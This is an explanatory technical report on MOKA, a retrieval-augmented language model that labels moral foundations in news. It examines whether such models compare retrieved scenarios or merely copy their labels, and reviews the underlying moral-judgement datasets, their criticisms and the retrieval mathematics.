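# Language models that retrieve labelled moral examples, and how they are kept from copying the labels

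## Background: moral labels, retrieval and two meanings of memorising

A language model that classifies moral situations can use a *scenario bank*, a store of short scenarios that each have a label such as "morally wrong". A scenario together with its label is a *moral example*. For each new text, called the *input*, a search step fetches the few examples whose scenarios are most similar to it. The model reads these examples, including their labels, along with the input before it answers.

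Suppose the input is "helping a friend spread fake news", and the search returns these:

- ("helping a friend", "morally good")
- ("helping a friend move house", "morally good")
- ("spreading a false rumour", "morally wrong")

A model could compare the input with each scenario. The first two scenarios share the input's opening words, but only the third shares the feature that makes the input wrong, so the answer should be "morally wrong". A model that just repeated the most common label would answer "morally good", as would one that copied the label of the scenario with the most similar wording. The input and the first scenario come from *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, in which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a system called Delphi to predict people's everyday moral judgements. Delphi answered "it's good" to the short version and "it's bad" to the long one. The other two scenarios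 were invented for illustration.

*Label copying* means giving a retrieved label as the answer without checking that its scenario matches the input in the respects that matter. It often gives the right answer. If the input were "helping a friend carry the shopping", comparing the scenarios and copying the label would both produce "morally good", so the answer wouldn't show which the model had done. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, make this point about language models in general. They tested 17 models on prompts built from made-up words, in which copying the nearest example gives one answer and applying the prompt's own definitions gives another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer. The task has no moral content, but the same ambiguity applies to moral labels, where a model could score highly either by comparing scenarios or by copying.

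Writers on machine ethics have a similar worry. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable outputs) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). It uses Haas and colleagues' term "facsimile problem" for a model that imitates the surface of moral reasoning. Label copying is a much narrower failure and is easier to test, because an experimenter can change a retrieved label and see whether the answer changes.

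The main system in this area is MOKA ("moral knowledge augmentation"), which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) built to find morally loaded events in news articles. It is based on Flan-T5-large, a language model with about 770 million parameters. Its task is to recognise the morality that a text expresses, not to decide whether an act is right.

### Models, parameters and embeddings

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) compare generating text to repeatedly making and rolling a die with billions of sides. More likely words take up more sides, and each roll picks the next word to add to the text. The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts.

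Flan-T5 has two parts. The *encoder* reads the whole input and turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context. The *decoder* uses those lists to write the output one token at a time.

A list of numbers that represents a piece of text is an *embedding*. Texts with similar content tend to get similar embeddings, so a program can compare two texts by arithmetic. MOKA's search uses the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two embeddings and adds up the results:

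$$\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{s}=\sum_i q_i s_i$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. An input at (0.9, 0.4) scores 0.76 against a scenario at (0.8, 0.1) and 0.45 against one at (0.1, 0.9), so the search ranks the first scenario higher. *Top-K retrieval* keeps the K stored examples whose scenarios score highest. MOKA uses K = 3.

Two texts can have a high similarity score and still deserve different labels, because a very small change of wording can reverse the verdict on a moral scenario. Schröder and colleagues took 30 scenarios from earlier psychology studies and altered them, sometimes by a single letter. "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". On a scale where negative numbers mean immoral, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, hardly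 moved (−3.90 to −3.82). When an "elderly neighbor" shut out of an elevator became an "elderly mosquito", the human rating rose from −2.36 to 1.22 and the model's from −3.47 to −3.28. But the model's rating shifted more than the human rating when copying a classmate's answer sheet became copying the classmate's notes.

The scenario pairs in that experiment are relevant to retrieval because they are almost identical as strings but need different labels. A model is most likely to copy a retrieved label when two scenarios are this similar, and in these pairs the copied label would be wrong. The experiment itself did not use retrieval, and its results for GPT-4o-mini do not show how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

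### Training, retrieval and examples in the input

Developers usually train a language model in stages. *Pre-training* adjusts the model's parameters on a large body of text so that it learns general patterns. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the parameters further on a smaller dataset for one task. Zhang and colleagues further pre-trained Flan-T5 on moral material and then fine-tuned it on news.

*Masked language modelling* is a common pre-training method that hides a word and trains the model to predict it from the rest of the text. For example, the model should predict "news" for the blank in "helping a friend spread fake ___". Nobody has to write labels, because the hidden word is the correct answer. MOKA's *retrieved label masking* similarly hides the label of a retrieved example and trains the model to predict it.

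*Retrieval augmentation* adds a search step to a model, so that it reads text from an outside store before it answers. This puts some of the model's knowledge in a place where people can inspect and edit it without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues also cite provenance, the ability to trace what material went into an answer, as an advantage. This advantage is limited, because a record of the three retrieved examples shows what the model received but not whether it compared them with the input or only counted their labels.

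*In-context learning* also relies on labelled examples in the input. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) defines it as learning a task from a few demonstrations without updating the model's parameters. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) describes the prompt as a series of cases with their answers, followed by a final case whose answer the model has to predict. With moral examples, the answered cases are the retrieved scenarios with their labels, and the final case is the new text.

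MOKA is only partly a case of this. Its retrieved examples arrive in the input, but Zhang and colleagues also trained the model's parameters with such examples in the input, so training shaped how the model uses them. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, call this in-context fine-tuning. A habit of copying labels could come from the original model or from the later training, and the remedies might differ.

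### Moral Foundations Theory and MOKA's task

MOKA's categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 and later developed with Jesse Graham and others. The theory holds that moral concern has several separate sources, called foundations. The original version has five, each with a virtue and a vice: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation. MOKA uses five labels (the foundations) in some tasks and ten (the individual virtues and vices) in others. The list is provisional. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying research is mostly Western, and largely from the United States, and that later work has split fairness into equality and proportionality and proposed adding liberty and honour.

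To train and test MOKA, Zhang and colleagues had annotators mark 5,494 moral events in 474 news articles, recording who acts in each event, who is affected and which moralities it embodies. In one sentence, a court *invalidated* the Defense of Marriage Act. The event's labels are fairness and care because the ruling benefited same-sex couples, although the sentence doesn't mention them and the verb alone suggests harm.

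Under the annotation guidelines, annotators should label from the author's point of view, considering what the author implies by including the event, and the label should reflect how the people affected perceive it. An annotator who thinks the ruling was a mistake should still write down fairness and care. The task is to recognise *expressed* morality, whereas Delphi's task is to judge the act. A model could label every event in a propaganda article correctly and still judge the acts terribly, or be unable to judge them at all. An improvement in MOKA's scores is therefore evidence about how well a model reads moral content, and only indirectly about its moral judgement.

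Annotators still disagreed sometimes, labelling the same court decision harm or care depending on which affected party they had in mind. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.67 for the morality labels when two people annotated an article independently. It was 0.92 when the second person only revised the first person's work. I think the lower figure is a better indication of how well-defined the task is, because a reviser starts from existing labels.

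Many of the stored labels in MOKA's banks are verdicts on acts, such as "morally good", while others name moral foundations. A model can copy a retrieved label outright only if the label is also a possible answer, as when MOKA pre-trains on a bank's own scenarios or when the bank's labels name foundations. A model choosing between care/harm and loyalty/betrayal can't answer "morally wrong", though retrieving that label may still influence its choice.

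Zhang and colleagues report most of their results as *F1*, a score from 0 to 100. Suppose 40 events carry the label harm, and a model predicts harm 50 times and is right in 30 of them. Its precision (the share of its predictions that are right) is 60%, and its recall (the share of true cases it finds) is 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 60\times 75}{60+75}\approx 66.7$$

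For foundations they use weighted F1, which averages the labels' scores in proportion to how common each label is. Care/harm makes up 51.6% of the moralities in their dataset and sanctity/degradation 1.0%, so a model that missed every case of sanctity/degradation would lose about one point at most.

### Two meanings of memorising

In most research on language models, *memorisation* means storing training data in the model's parameters. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives a testable definition, under which a string is extractable if the model, given the text that preceded it in the training data, reproduces it exactly when always choosing the most likely next token. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable. *Extracting memorized pieces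 of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies similar tests to books such as *The Great Gatsby* and treats successful extraction as evidence that the parameters encode the passage.

Labels can end up there too. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reviews earlier findings that neural networks can memorise training labels, including wrong ones, and still generalise well to new cases. This is what machine-learning researchers normally mean by "memorising labels".

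Label copying happens at inference, when the model repeats a label from a retrieved example in its input. If the example is removed, the model no longer has a label to copy, whereas a label stored in its parameters during training remains available without any examples.

Malu and colleagues measured this difference on translation tasks. They estimated how far a model relies on its parameters by comparing its output with no examples to its output with random, unhelpful ones. The closer the two outputs, the less the context matters. To test for copying, they placed a paraphrase of the input among random examples and then shuffled the labels so that every example had the wrong one. A model that uses similarity should follow the label now attached to the paraphrase, while one that copies blindly may reproduce another example's label. They call this a stress test because no model would meet such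 shuffled examples in normal use.

Their blind copying occurs regardless of how similar an example is to the input. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) describes a "copying effect" in which predictions lean heavily towards the labels of examples that closely resemble the input. This report counts both as label copying, because a close resemblance in wording doesn't establish that two cases match morally.

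The two meanings of memorising are harder to separate in practice than in definition. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) repeats the extraction test with other text placed before the training passage, and finds that models reproduce some strings whatever text comes first but others only in certain contexts. Retrieved examples might therefore prompt a model to recall a label it memorised in training, as well as giving it one to copy.

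Storage space is unlikely to prevent this. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models in the GPT family can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that estimate also held for Flan-T5, a model of MOKA's size could hold roughly 2.8 billion bits, though Flan-T5 has a different design and already uses some of its capacity for other text. Recording the label for each of the 400,000 examples in MOKA's largest bank would take fewer than a million bits, since there are only three possible labels.

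Zhang and colleagues write that masking keeps MOKA from "simply memorizing retrieved labels", by which they mean copying the labels that the search has just placed in the input. The "trivial inferences" they want to avoid are answers read off from those labels. Masking doesn't obviously prevent memorisation in the weights, because a model that has to restore a hidden label could work it out from the scenario or recall it from having seen the same example before.

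## The bank of labelled moral examples

Zhang and colleagues built MOKA's seven scenario banks from three existing datasets. Two banks come from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations that Jiang and colleagues assembled to train Delphi. Three come from Social Chemistry 101, a set of short social norms that Maxwell Forbes and colleagues released in 2020. The other two come from ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* to test how well language models predict widely shared moral judgements.

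| Source | Bank | Possible labels | Number of examples | One example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi's Norm Bank | Moral agreement | morally agree, morally disagree | 200,000 | A statement that it is fine to take over someone else's account: morally disagree |
| Delphi's Norm Bank | Moral judgement | morally good, morally wrong, amoral | 400,000 | "enjoying your life with your family": morally good |
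| ETHICS | Deontology | morally reasonable, morally unreasonable | 18,164 | A fireman thinks he "should light a lot of matches": morally unreasonable |
| ETHICS | Justice | morally reasonable, morally unreasonable | 21,791 | Someone stops exercising with a trainer because "She had a death in her family": morally reasonable |
| Social Chemistry | Judgement | morally good, morally wrong, amoral | 122,906 | "Wasting your money on something you don't like": morally wrong |
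| Social Chemistry | Foundation | the five foundations, amoral | 122,906 | "stay in communication with friends": loyalty-betrayal |
| Social Chemistry | Morality | the ten virtues and vices, amoral | 122,906 | "faking your relationships": cheating |

The Delphi banks are samples of the Norm Bank, because using all of it would have made training too slow. The ETHICS banks are exactly the same sizes as that dataset's development splits, the portions meant for training. The Social Chemistry banks hold the same scenarios under three sets of labels, so the kind of label the model reads depends on the bank. "Faking your relationships" is labelled "cheating" in one bank and would presumably be labelled "fairness-cheating" and "morally wrong" in the other two.

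### Who wrote the scenarios and who labelled them

Social Chemistry starts from 104,000 situations taken from two Reddit forums (one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and one for confessions), the Dear Abby advice column and a collection of short stories. Paid online crowdworkers wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb" about these situations. Each rule joins a judgement, such as "it's rude", to an action, such as "running the blender at 5am". Further annotations record details such as the moral foundation involved and whether the action is legal.

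Each scenario in MOKA's bank is just the action, so the person who wrote it had already judged it. None of MOKA's published examples include the original situation, so a reader of "faking your relationships" can't tell who faked what, or why. There are nearly three rules per situation, so workers could write conflicting ones, and Jiang and colleagues' description of the dataset doesn't mention a vote or threshold for settling disagreement.

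Jiang and colleagues collected no new judgements for the Norm Bank. They took over the crowdworkers' labels "as is" from Social Chemistry, the short everyday scenarios in ETHICS, and two further datasets:

- In Moral Stories, crowdworkers received a norm and wrote one action that follows it and one that violates it. The label comes from the instruction, so there was no vote.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains social media posts that annotators marked for offensive or lewd content. Jiang and colleagues turned each post into the act of saying it, and labelled the act bad if the post was offensive or lewd.

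The fifth part, which is small, comes from a dataset called Scruples and contains comparisons between pairs of situations. The researchers then created more entries by adding context, turning statements into questions and varying the grammar, so "eating pizza" might also appear as "ate pizza". The 1.7 million entries therefore represent far fewer separate moral cases.

For the justice and deontology parts of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues recruited English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers had to pass a qualification test before writing scenarios. Five other workers relabelled each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed, so these two banks should contain few disputed cases. The labels a model retrieves also don't record whether the vote was unanimous.

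The labels mean different things in the three sources. Jiang and colleagues say theirs describe the crowdworkers' values, and they don't endorse particular judgements as correct. In the agreement part of the Norm Bank, however, the label is supposed to show whether "general society" agrees with a statement, which is a much stronger claim than that some crowdworkers agree. In the justice part of ETHICS, "reasonable" means that annotators could easily imagine an ordinary person giving that justification in ordinary circumstances, so an explanation can be reasonable without being right. Zhang and colleagues reword this label as "morally reasonable", which sounds more like a verdict.

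### Overlap between the banks

Most of the material in MOKA's seven banks goes back to one dataset, Social Chemistry, so the banks are not independent bodies of moral opinion. Social Chemistry supplied about 972,000 of the 1.16 million entries in the part of the Norm Bank that judges situations, and all of the roughly 478,000 statements in the agreement part. Together these make up 87% of the Norm Bank. Moral Stories adds 9%, and its crowdworkers wrote their stories around norms from Social Chemistry. Five of the seven banks therefore come entirely or mostly from Social Chemistry.

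MOKA's two ETHICS banks are more independent of the Norm Bank. They use the justice and deontology sections of ETHICS, while the only ETHICS material in the Norm Bank comes from the section on everyday moral intuitions.

Zhang and colleagues connected MOKA to one bank at a time. They report, without figures, that merging all seven did not improve performance. One plausible reason is that the banks overlap. MOKA retrieves only three examples, and in a merged bank all three could be the same Social Chemistry action with different labels. The model would then have one case to compare with the input instead of three. Mixing the label sets may also have hurt, since "morally reasonable" and "loyalty-betrayal" are different kinds of label.

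### Near-identical scenarios with opposite labels

Hendrycks and colleagues collected contrast sets, which are groups of similar scenarios that need different labels, to stop a model from scoring well by associating certain words with certain answers.

The justice section has two kinds of group. In one, a worker described how a character usually treats somebody, then wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for treating that person differently. In the other, the worker wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z". The four claims had to have a small Damerau-Levenshtein distance between them, meaning that few single-character insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps were needed to turn one into another.

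The deontology section, which covers duties, has no such distance rule, but its scenarios share an opening. One group begins "I am a teacher at a high school" and continues with these supposed duties:

- "I should give feedback to my students."
- "I should cook dinner for my students."
- "I should let students cheat on their tests."

Of the three, giving feedback is the only reasonable duty for a teacher. All three mention students and follow the same opening, so a similarity search could easily return them together.

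Suppose the input is one member of a justice group of four, and the search returns the other three. One of them has the input's label and two have the opposite label. A model that copied the majority label would be wrong every time, and one that copied a label at random would be right a third of the time. A model would have to compare the explanations to do better. However, the search may not return all three, and removing disputed examples may have left some groups incomplete.

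These groups were hard for language models in 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues gave credit only when a model labelled every scenario in a group correctly, so random guessing would succeed about 6.3% of the time. After training on the development splits, their best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 59.9% of the justice groups and 64.1% of the deontology groups right. It scored 38.2% and 37.2% on a harder test set, which they had filled with the examples that were most difficult for two small models. MOKA's banks match the development splits in size, so they probably lack those examples and over-represent scenarios whose wording reveals the label.

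The Norm Bank has opposed pairs too. For the agreement part, Jiang and colleagues used a program to reverse the judgement in each rule of thumb. "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" should get agreement, and the same sentence with "wrong" in place of "okay" should get disagreement. MOKA's bank holds a sample of 200,000 of the roughly 478,000 statements, so it probably contains many statements without their opposites. In the part that judges situations, the grammatical variants of an action keep the same label, so copying the label of "ate pizza" for "eating pizza" would always be right.

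### Stored cases and stored concepts

Developers could store concepts, such as a definition of cheating or a guideline on whose point of view to take, instead of labelled cases. Zhang and colleagues chose cases because they accepted Jiang and colleagues' argument that people can apply abstract moral principles directly but machines can't.

Later results have weakened that argument. In *Rethinking Machine Ethics*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to analyse a scenario under a named moral theory before judging it. They tested 200 cases from each of three sections of ETHICS. Telling GPT-4 to consider justice raised accuracy on the justice section from 77.0% to 81.5%, and telling it to consider duties raised accuracy on the deontology section from 59.0% to 88.5%. On each section, the theory behind that section worked better than the other theories they tried. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge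 that GPT-4 may have seen the test cases in training, but that would also have raised its accuracy without the theory.

Their instructions were short, and the one for justice only mentioned impartiality and desert (what a person deserves). GPT-4 had to supply the rest from its own knowledge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a capable model can use moral concepts, but it doesn't show what retrieving them from a store would add. Researchers took up that question in 2026.

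Unlike labelled examples, concepts identify what matters. The example ("helping a friend", "morally good") doesn't show which feature led to the label, or what would change it. A definition of honesty would point a model towards the fake news in "helping a friend spread fake news". A definition also contains no verdict on a similar case for the model to copy. The model might still take a shortcut, for example by answering "care/harm" because the search returned the definition of care/harm.

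Concepts are less useful when they conflict. Jiang and colleagues give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting people. A store containing both norms doesn't settle which should take priority, but a labelled example of such a lie does, at least for that case. The choice of concept can also decide the answer. Zhou and colleagues asked a model whether it was all right to expect a roommate to pay her share of the internet bill while she was away. Using justice, the model answered that this might be unfair because she hadn't used the service, but using deontology, it treated the bill as a shared responsibility.

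A model can also apply a concept too broadly. When told to look for violated norms, negative feelings and possible harm, GPT-4 objected to playing baseball in a grandmother's backyard because somebody might get hurt or irritated. A few labelled examples of harmless games might have corrected this.

### Criticism of the labels

The reuse of Social Chemistry in MOKA's banks is typical of the field. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026), surveyed 45 datasets and found that 27 are connected by reuse. Most of these derive from ETHICS, Social Chemistry or Scruples, all of which rely heavily on Reddit and crowdworkers. A new dataset can therefore repeat the faults of an old one while appearing to be independent evidence.

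Clausen and colleagues object to who supplied the judgements. The Reddit forums over-represent young men in North America, and crowdworkers are often young, liberal and North American. ETHICS comes with no demographic information about its annotators, and Social Chemistry with only a little.

They also object that ETHICS is presented as representing moral theories, but anonymous crowdworkers turned those theories into scenarios. In their view, many of the resulting scenarios concern common sense, personal preference or etiquette. MOKA's own sample from the deontology bank supports this view. In it, a fireman thinks his job is to light matches, and recognising his mistake takes little understanding of moral duty.

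In Zhou and colleagues' error analysis, GPT-4 disagreed with the ETHICS label in about 37 of the 200 justice cases. The researchers attributed 43% of these disagreements to a questionable label, 38% to missing context, and only 19% to the model's reasoning. In one case, a parent stopped helping a daughter get ready for school because she had been mean to her peers. The ETHICS label for this is "unjust", while GPT-4 answered that the daughter might deserve it. For deontology, the researchers attributed 31% of about 23 disagreements to a questionable label and 39% to missing context.

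By this count, roughly 15% of the justice cases and 8% of the deontology cases had a faulty label or too little context. The researchers judged the cases themselves, and another team might have counted fewer. But they checked only cases where GPT-4 disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any faulty label that GPT-4 agreed with.

Jiang and colleagues, who created the datasets, had anticipated some of the criticism. They accept that a model trained on crowdworkers' judgements can pick up their prejudices, and they included the Social Bias Inference Corpus partly to counter racism and sexism. They defend the general approach by arguing that society has no agreed set of moral principles, so scientists who programmed in principles would be imposing their own. They also cite research in experimental philosophy which found that people's intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic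 groups.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted future datasets to cover more communities, but they thought their focus on uncontroversial cases limited the problem. To check this, they asked English-speaking workers in India to relabel the test set of everyday scenarios. The majority answer matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and they suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. The result is only modestly reassuring, because they had already removed the contested examples and did not repeat the check for justice or deontology.

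Zhou and colleagues found a stronger sign of cultural influence in the everyday scenarios from ETHICS and Social Chemistry. When they told GPT-4 to judge from the perspective of an English-speaking community, its average agreement with the labels rose from 84.7% to 88.9%. Without that instruction, it had objected to someone pulling out a phone at a cash register, which is labelled acceptable in the dataset.

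An American slant is probably less harmful in MOKA than in a general moral adviser, because MOKA is meant to identify the values expressed in American news. Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about the size of ETHICS may be more relevant. They considered it large enough to test a model's knowledge of ethics, but too small to teach ethics soundly. Zhang and colleagues did use it for teaching, since they pre-trained MOKA on these banks and then had the model retrieve examples from them.

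## Retrieving the nearest examples and joining them to the input

MOKA's search compares the input with the stored scenarios, not with their labels. Zhang and colleagues treat each scenario as a *key* and its label as the *value*, like a word and its definition in a dictionary. The search can find scenarios that resemble the input, but it can't check whether their labels fit the input.

MOKA handles an input in five steps:

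1. Before any input arrives, the Flan-T5 encoder turns every scenario in the bank into an embedding.
2. The same encoder turns the input into an embedding.
3. A search program called ScaNN finds the three scenarios whose embeddings have the largest dot products with the input's embedding.
4. MOKA joins these scenarios and their labels to the text of the input.
5. The encoder reads the joined text, and the decoder writes the answer.

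### The search and the joined text

Let $(s_1,\ell_1),\dots,(s_N,\ell_N)$ be the scenarios and labels in the bank, let $x$ be the input, and let $E$ turn a text into a single embedding. Each scenario's score is

$$\text{score}(x,s_i)=E(x)\cdot E(s_i)$$

If $s_{(1)}$, $s_{(2)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the three highest-scoring scenarios, the model reads

$$\tilde{x}=s_{(1)}\oplus\ell_{(1)}\oplus s_{(2)}\oplus\ell_{(2)}\oplus s_{(3)}\oplus\ell_{(3)}\oplus x$$

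where $\oplus$ means placing one text after another. The decoder then writes an answer $y$ token by token, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y\mid\tilde{x})=\prod_t P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\tilde{x})$$

For MOKA's foundation task, the answer is a list of one or more foundations, because an event can involve several.

Zhang and colleagues don't say how they combine the encoder's token embeddings into one embedding per text, though averaging is common. They also don't give the order of the joined text or the markers between its parts, so the order in the formula is an assumption. In April 2024, their public repository had the data but not yet the model code, so neither detail could be checked there.

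Computing every score exactly would be slow. Flan-T5-large's embeddings have 1,024 entries, so comparing one input with all 400,000 scenarios in the largest bank takes about 410 million multiplications. ScaNN saves time by compressing the embeddings and skipping groups that are unlikely to score highly, but it can occasionally miss a scenario that belongs in the top three.

Zhang and colleagues search with the Flan-T5 encoder so that the search and the model's later reasoning share one embedding space. However, Flan-T5's developers trained the encoder to support text generation, not to place morally similar texts close together, and steps 1 to 3 do not correct for this.

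The inputs also differ in form from the stored scenarios, which are often short phrases such as "stay in communication with friends". In the news tasks, the input is a four-sentence passage, usually the headline, the target sentence and the sentences on either side of it. A single embedding represents the whole passage. If the target sentence describes two events, one caring and one harmful, both share that passage and will probably retrieve much the same examples.

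### A worked example

Suppose the input is again "helping a friend spread fake news" and the bank holds five scenarios. The vectors below are invented and have three entries to keep the arithmetic simple. The entries roughly stand for friendship, information and household matters, in that order, though entries in real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings. The input's vector is (0.8, 0.5, 0.1).

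| Scenario | Label | Vector | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helping a friend | morally good | (0.9, 0.0, 0.2) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| helping a friend move house | morally good | (0.8, 0.0, 0.8) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| spreading a false rumour | morally wrong | (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| discussing the news with a friend | amoral | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| wasting food | morally wrong | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.22 | 0.25 |

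For "helping a friend", the dot product is

$$0.8\times0.9+0.5\times0.0+0.1\times0.2=0.74$$

The first three scenarios have the highest dot products, so the model might read:

> helping a friend: morally good. helping a friend move house: morally good. spreading a false rumour: morally wrong. Input: helping a friend spread fake news.

These are the same three examples as before, and the two highest-scoring scenarios have the misleading "morally good" labels. The search worked as intended, since all three scenarios resemble the input in some way, but it doesn't identify which resemblance matters.

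### How a label in the input affects the answer

Retrieved labels can change the model's answer without changing its parameters, because the answer also depends on the input text. The labels affect the answer mainly through *self-attention*, which lets each token's embedding draw on the embeddings of all the other tokens in the text.

In each layer of the encoder, the model multiplies the current embedding of every token by three matrices that it learned in training. This gives each token a query $\mathbf{q}$, a key $\mathbf{k}$ and a value $\mathbf{v}$. These work like the queries, keys and values of the search, but they belong to single tokens instead of whole scenarios. Leaving out an adjustment for the distance between tokens, the weight that token $i$ places on token $j$ is

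$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j)}{\sum_m\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_m)}$$

The weights for each token add up to 1. The layer uses them to compute a weighted average of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$, and adds the result to token $i$'s embedding.

Suppose the token "fake" in the input places a weight of 0.3 on the word "good" after "helping a friend", and 0.2 on the word "wrong" after "spreading a false rumour". If the value of "good" is (1, 0) and the value of "wrong" is (0, 1), the two words add (0.3, 0.2) to the embedding of "fake". If an experimenter changed the first label to "wrong" and the weights stayed the same, they would add (0, 0.5) instead. This would change the embedding of "fake" and affect every later layer, even though the learned matrices are the same.

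Flan-T5-large's encoder has 24 such layers, so the model can compare scenarios repeatedly. In the kind of comparison MOKA needs, early layers might relate "fake news" to "false rumour", and later layers might then give more weight to the label that follows "false rumour".

The decoder can also copy a label from the examples, even if the encoder did little to compare the scenarios. As it writes each token of the answer, the decoder attends to the encoder's output for every token in the joined text, including the labels, so it can place a large weight on one label and write the same word. Attention makes both comparison and copying possible, and training determines which one the model relies on.

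### Alternatives to MOKA's design

Zhang and colleagues don't report testing other similarity measures, values of K or ways of adding the retrieved examples. The worked example shows how much these choices could matter.

*Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{s})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{s}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert}$$

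Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the vectors, while a dot product also gives higher scores to longer vectors. In the table, the vector for "discussing the news with a friend" is short but points in almost the same direction as the input's, so the example ranks fourth by dot product and first by cosine similarity. A search by cosine similarity would replace the example about moving house with this one, and the model would receive one "amoral", one "morally good" and one "morally wrong" label. If all the vectors had the same length, the two measures would give the same ranking.

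With K fixed at three, the model gets three examples even when nothing in the bank is relevant. The Revision Transformer, a system for correcting a model's moral judgements, instead keeps every scenario whose score passes a threshold. If none passes, the model answers without examples. But a strict threshold can remove the most useful example. A threshold of 0.73 on the dot product would leave only ("helping a friend", "morally good") and remove the one example of spreading falsehoods. Thresholds are easier to set for cosine similarity, which always lies between −1 and 1, than for dot products, which have no fixed range.

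MOKA joins the examples to the input before encoding, which is called *early fusion*. Every token can then attend to every other token, so the model can compare the input with each scenario and the scenarios with one another. This also works with an ordinary language model, because the examples are just more text. The drawback is the extra computation, since the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length. If a passage has 120 tokens and each example has 15, adding three examples raises the number of pairs from 14,400 to 27,225, and adding thirty raises it to 324,900.

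In *late fusion*, the system processes the examples separately and combines the results afterwards. For instance, a model could answer once with each example and average its predictions:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,P(y\mid x,s_{(i)},\ell_{(i)})$$

Here the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and might be proportional to the search scores. This takes less compute when there are many examples, but the model never processes two examples together, so it can't detect that "helping a friend" and "helping a friend move house" make nearly the same point. In the simplest version, each example adds its weight to its own label, so the system copies labels by design. In the worked example, "morally good" would get 70% of the weight and "morally wrong" 30%.

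A third option is *cross-attention*, where the system encodes the examples separately and some of the model's layers attend to the stored results while processing the input. This avoids a long joined text and lets the system encode the examples in advance, but developers usually have to add layers and train the model to use them.

MOKA uses cross-attention for a second store, a memory of 891 moral words such as "threaten", which Zhang and colleagues took from two published dictionaries of moral language. Each word has a fixed embedding, the average of its embeddings in example sentences from online dictionaries. MOKA marks each moral word in the text and, after the eighth encoder layer, compares it with all 891 entries. It adds a weighted average of the entries to the word's own embedding and passes the result to the ninth layer. Two objectives train it to put weight on the correct entry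 and on other words with the same morality. The full system's scores include this memory, so they don't measure scenario retrieval alone. On eMFD, an existing set of news articles with moral foundation labels, Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 25.4 for Flan-T5 and 34.3 for MOKA with the deontology bank and the word memory, a 35% improvement. The deontology bank alone, with label masking in pre-training, reached 30.4, and the word memory alone reached 27.8.

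### Similar wording and moral similarity

A search based on embeddings can return scenarios that are worded like the input but need a different label, as with the opposed near-duplicates in ETHICS. It can also miss scenarios that raise the same moral concern in different words. Social Chemistry assigns the authority/subversion foundation to both "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed". The two share almost no words, so a search for one would be unlikely to return the other.

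Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* that moral classification is harder to learn than tasks that depend more directly on wording. They compared predicting moral foundations with sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Words such as "wonderful" and "dull" strongly indicate sentiment, but few words indicate a moral foundation as reliably.

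They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 7,500 randomly chosen cases per task, for ten passes through the data. Two of the four moral tasks used situations and rules of thumb from Social Chemistry, and the other two used the same kinds of text from the Moral Integrity Corpus, in which each situation is a prompt and a reply. The sentiment task used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). On all four moral tasks, BERT did much better on its training cases than on new ones. The two scores were much closer on SST.

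In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether more data would help. They reduced each moral task to two categories, to match SST, and increased the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 cases in steps of 2,000. Accuracy on new cases approached 100% for SST, but improved only slightly for the Moral Integrity Corpus and not at all for Social Chemistry.

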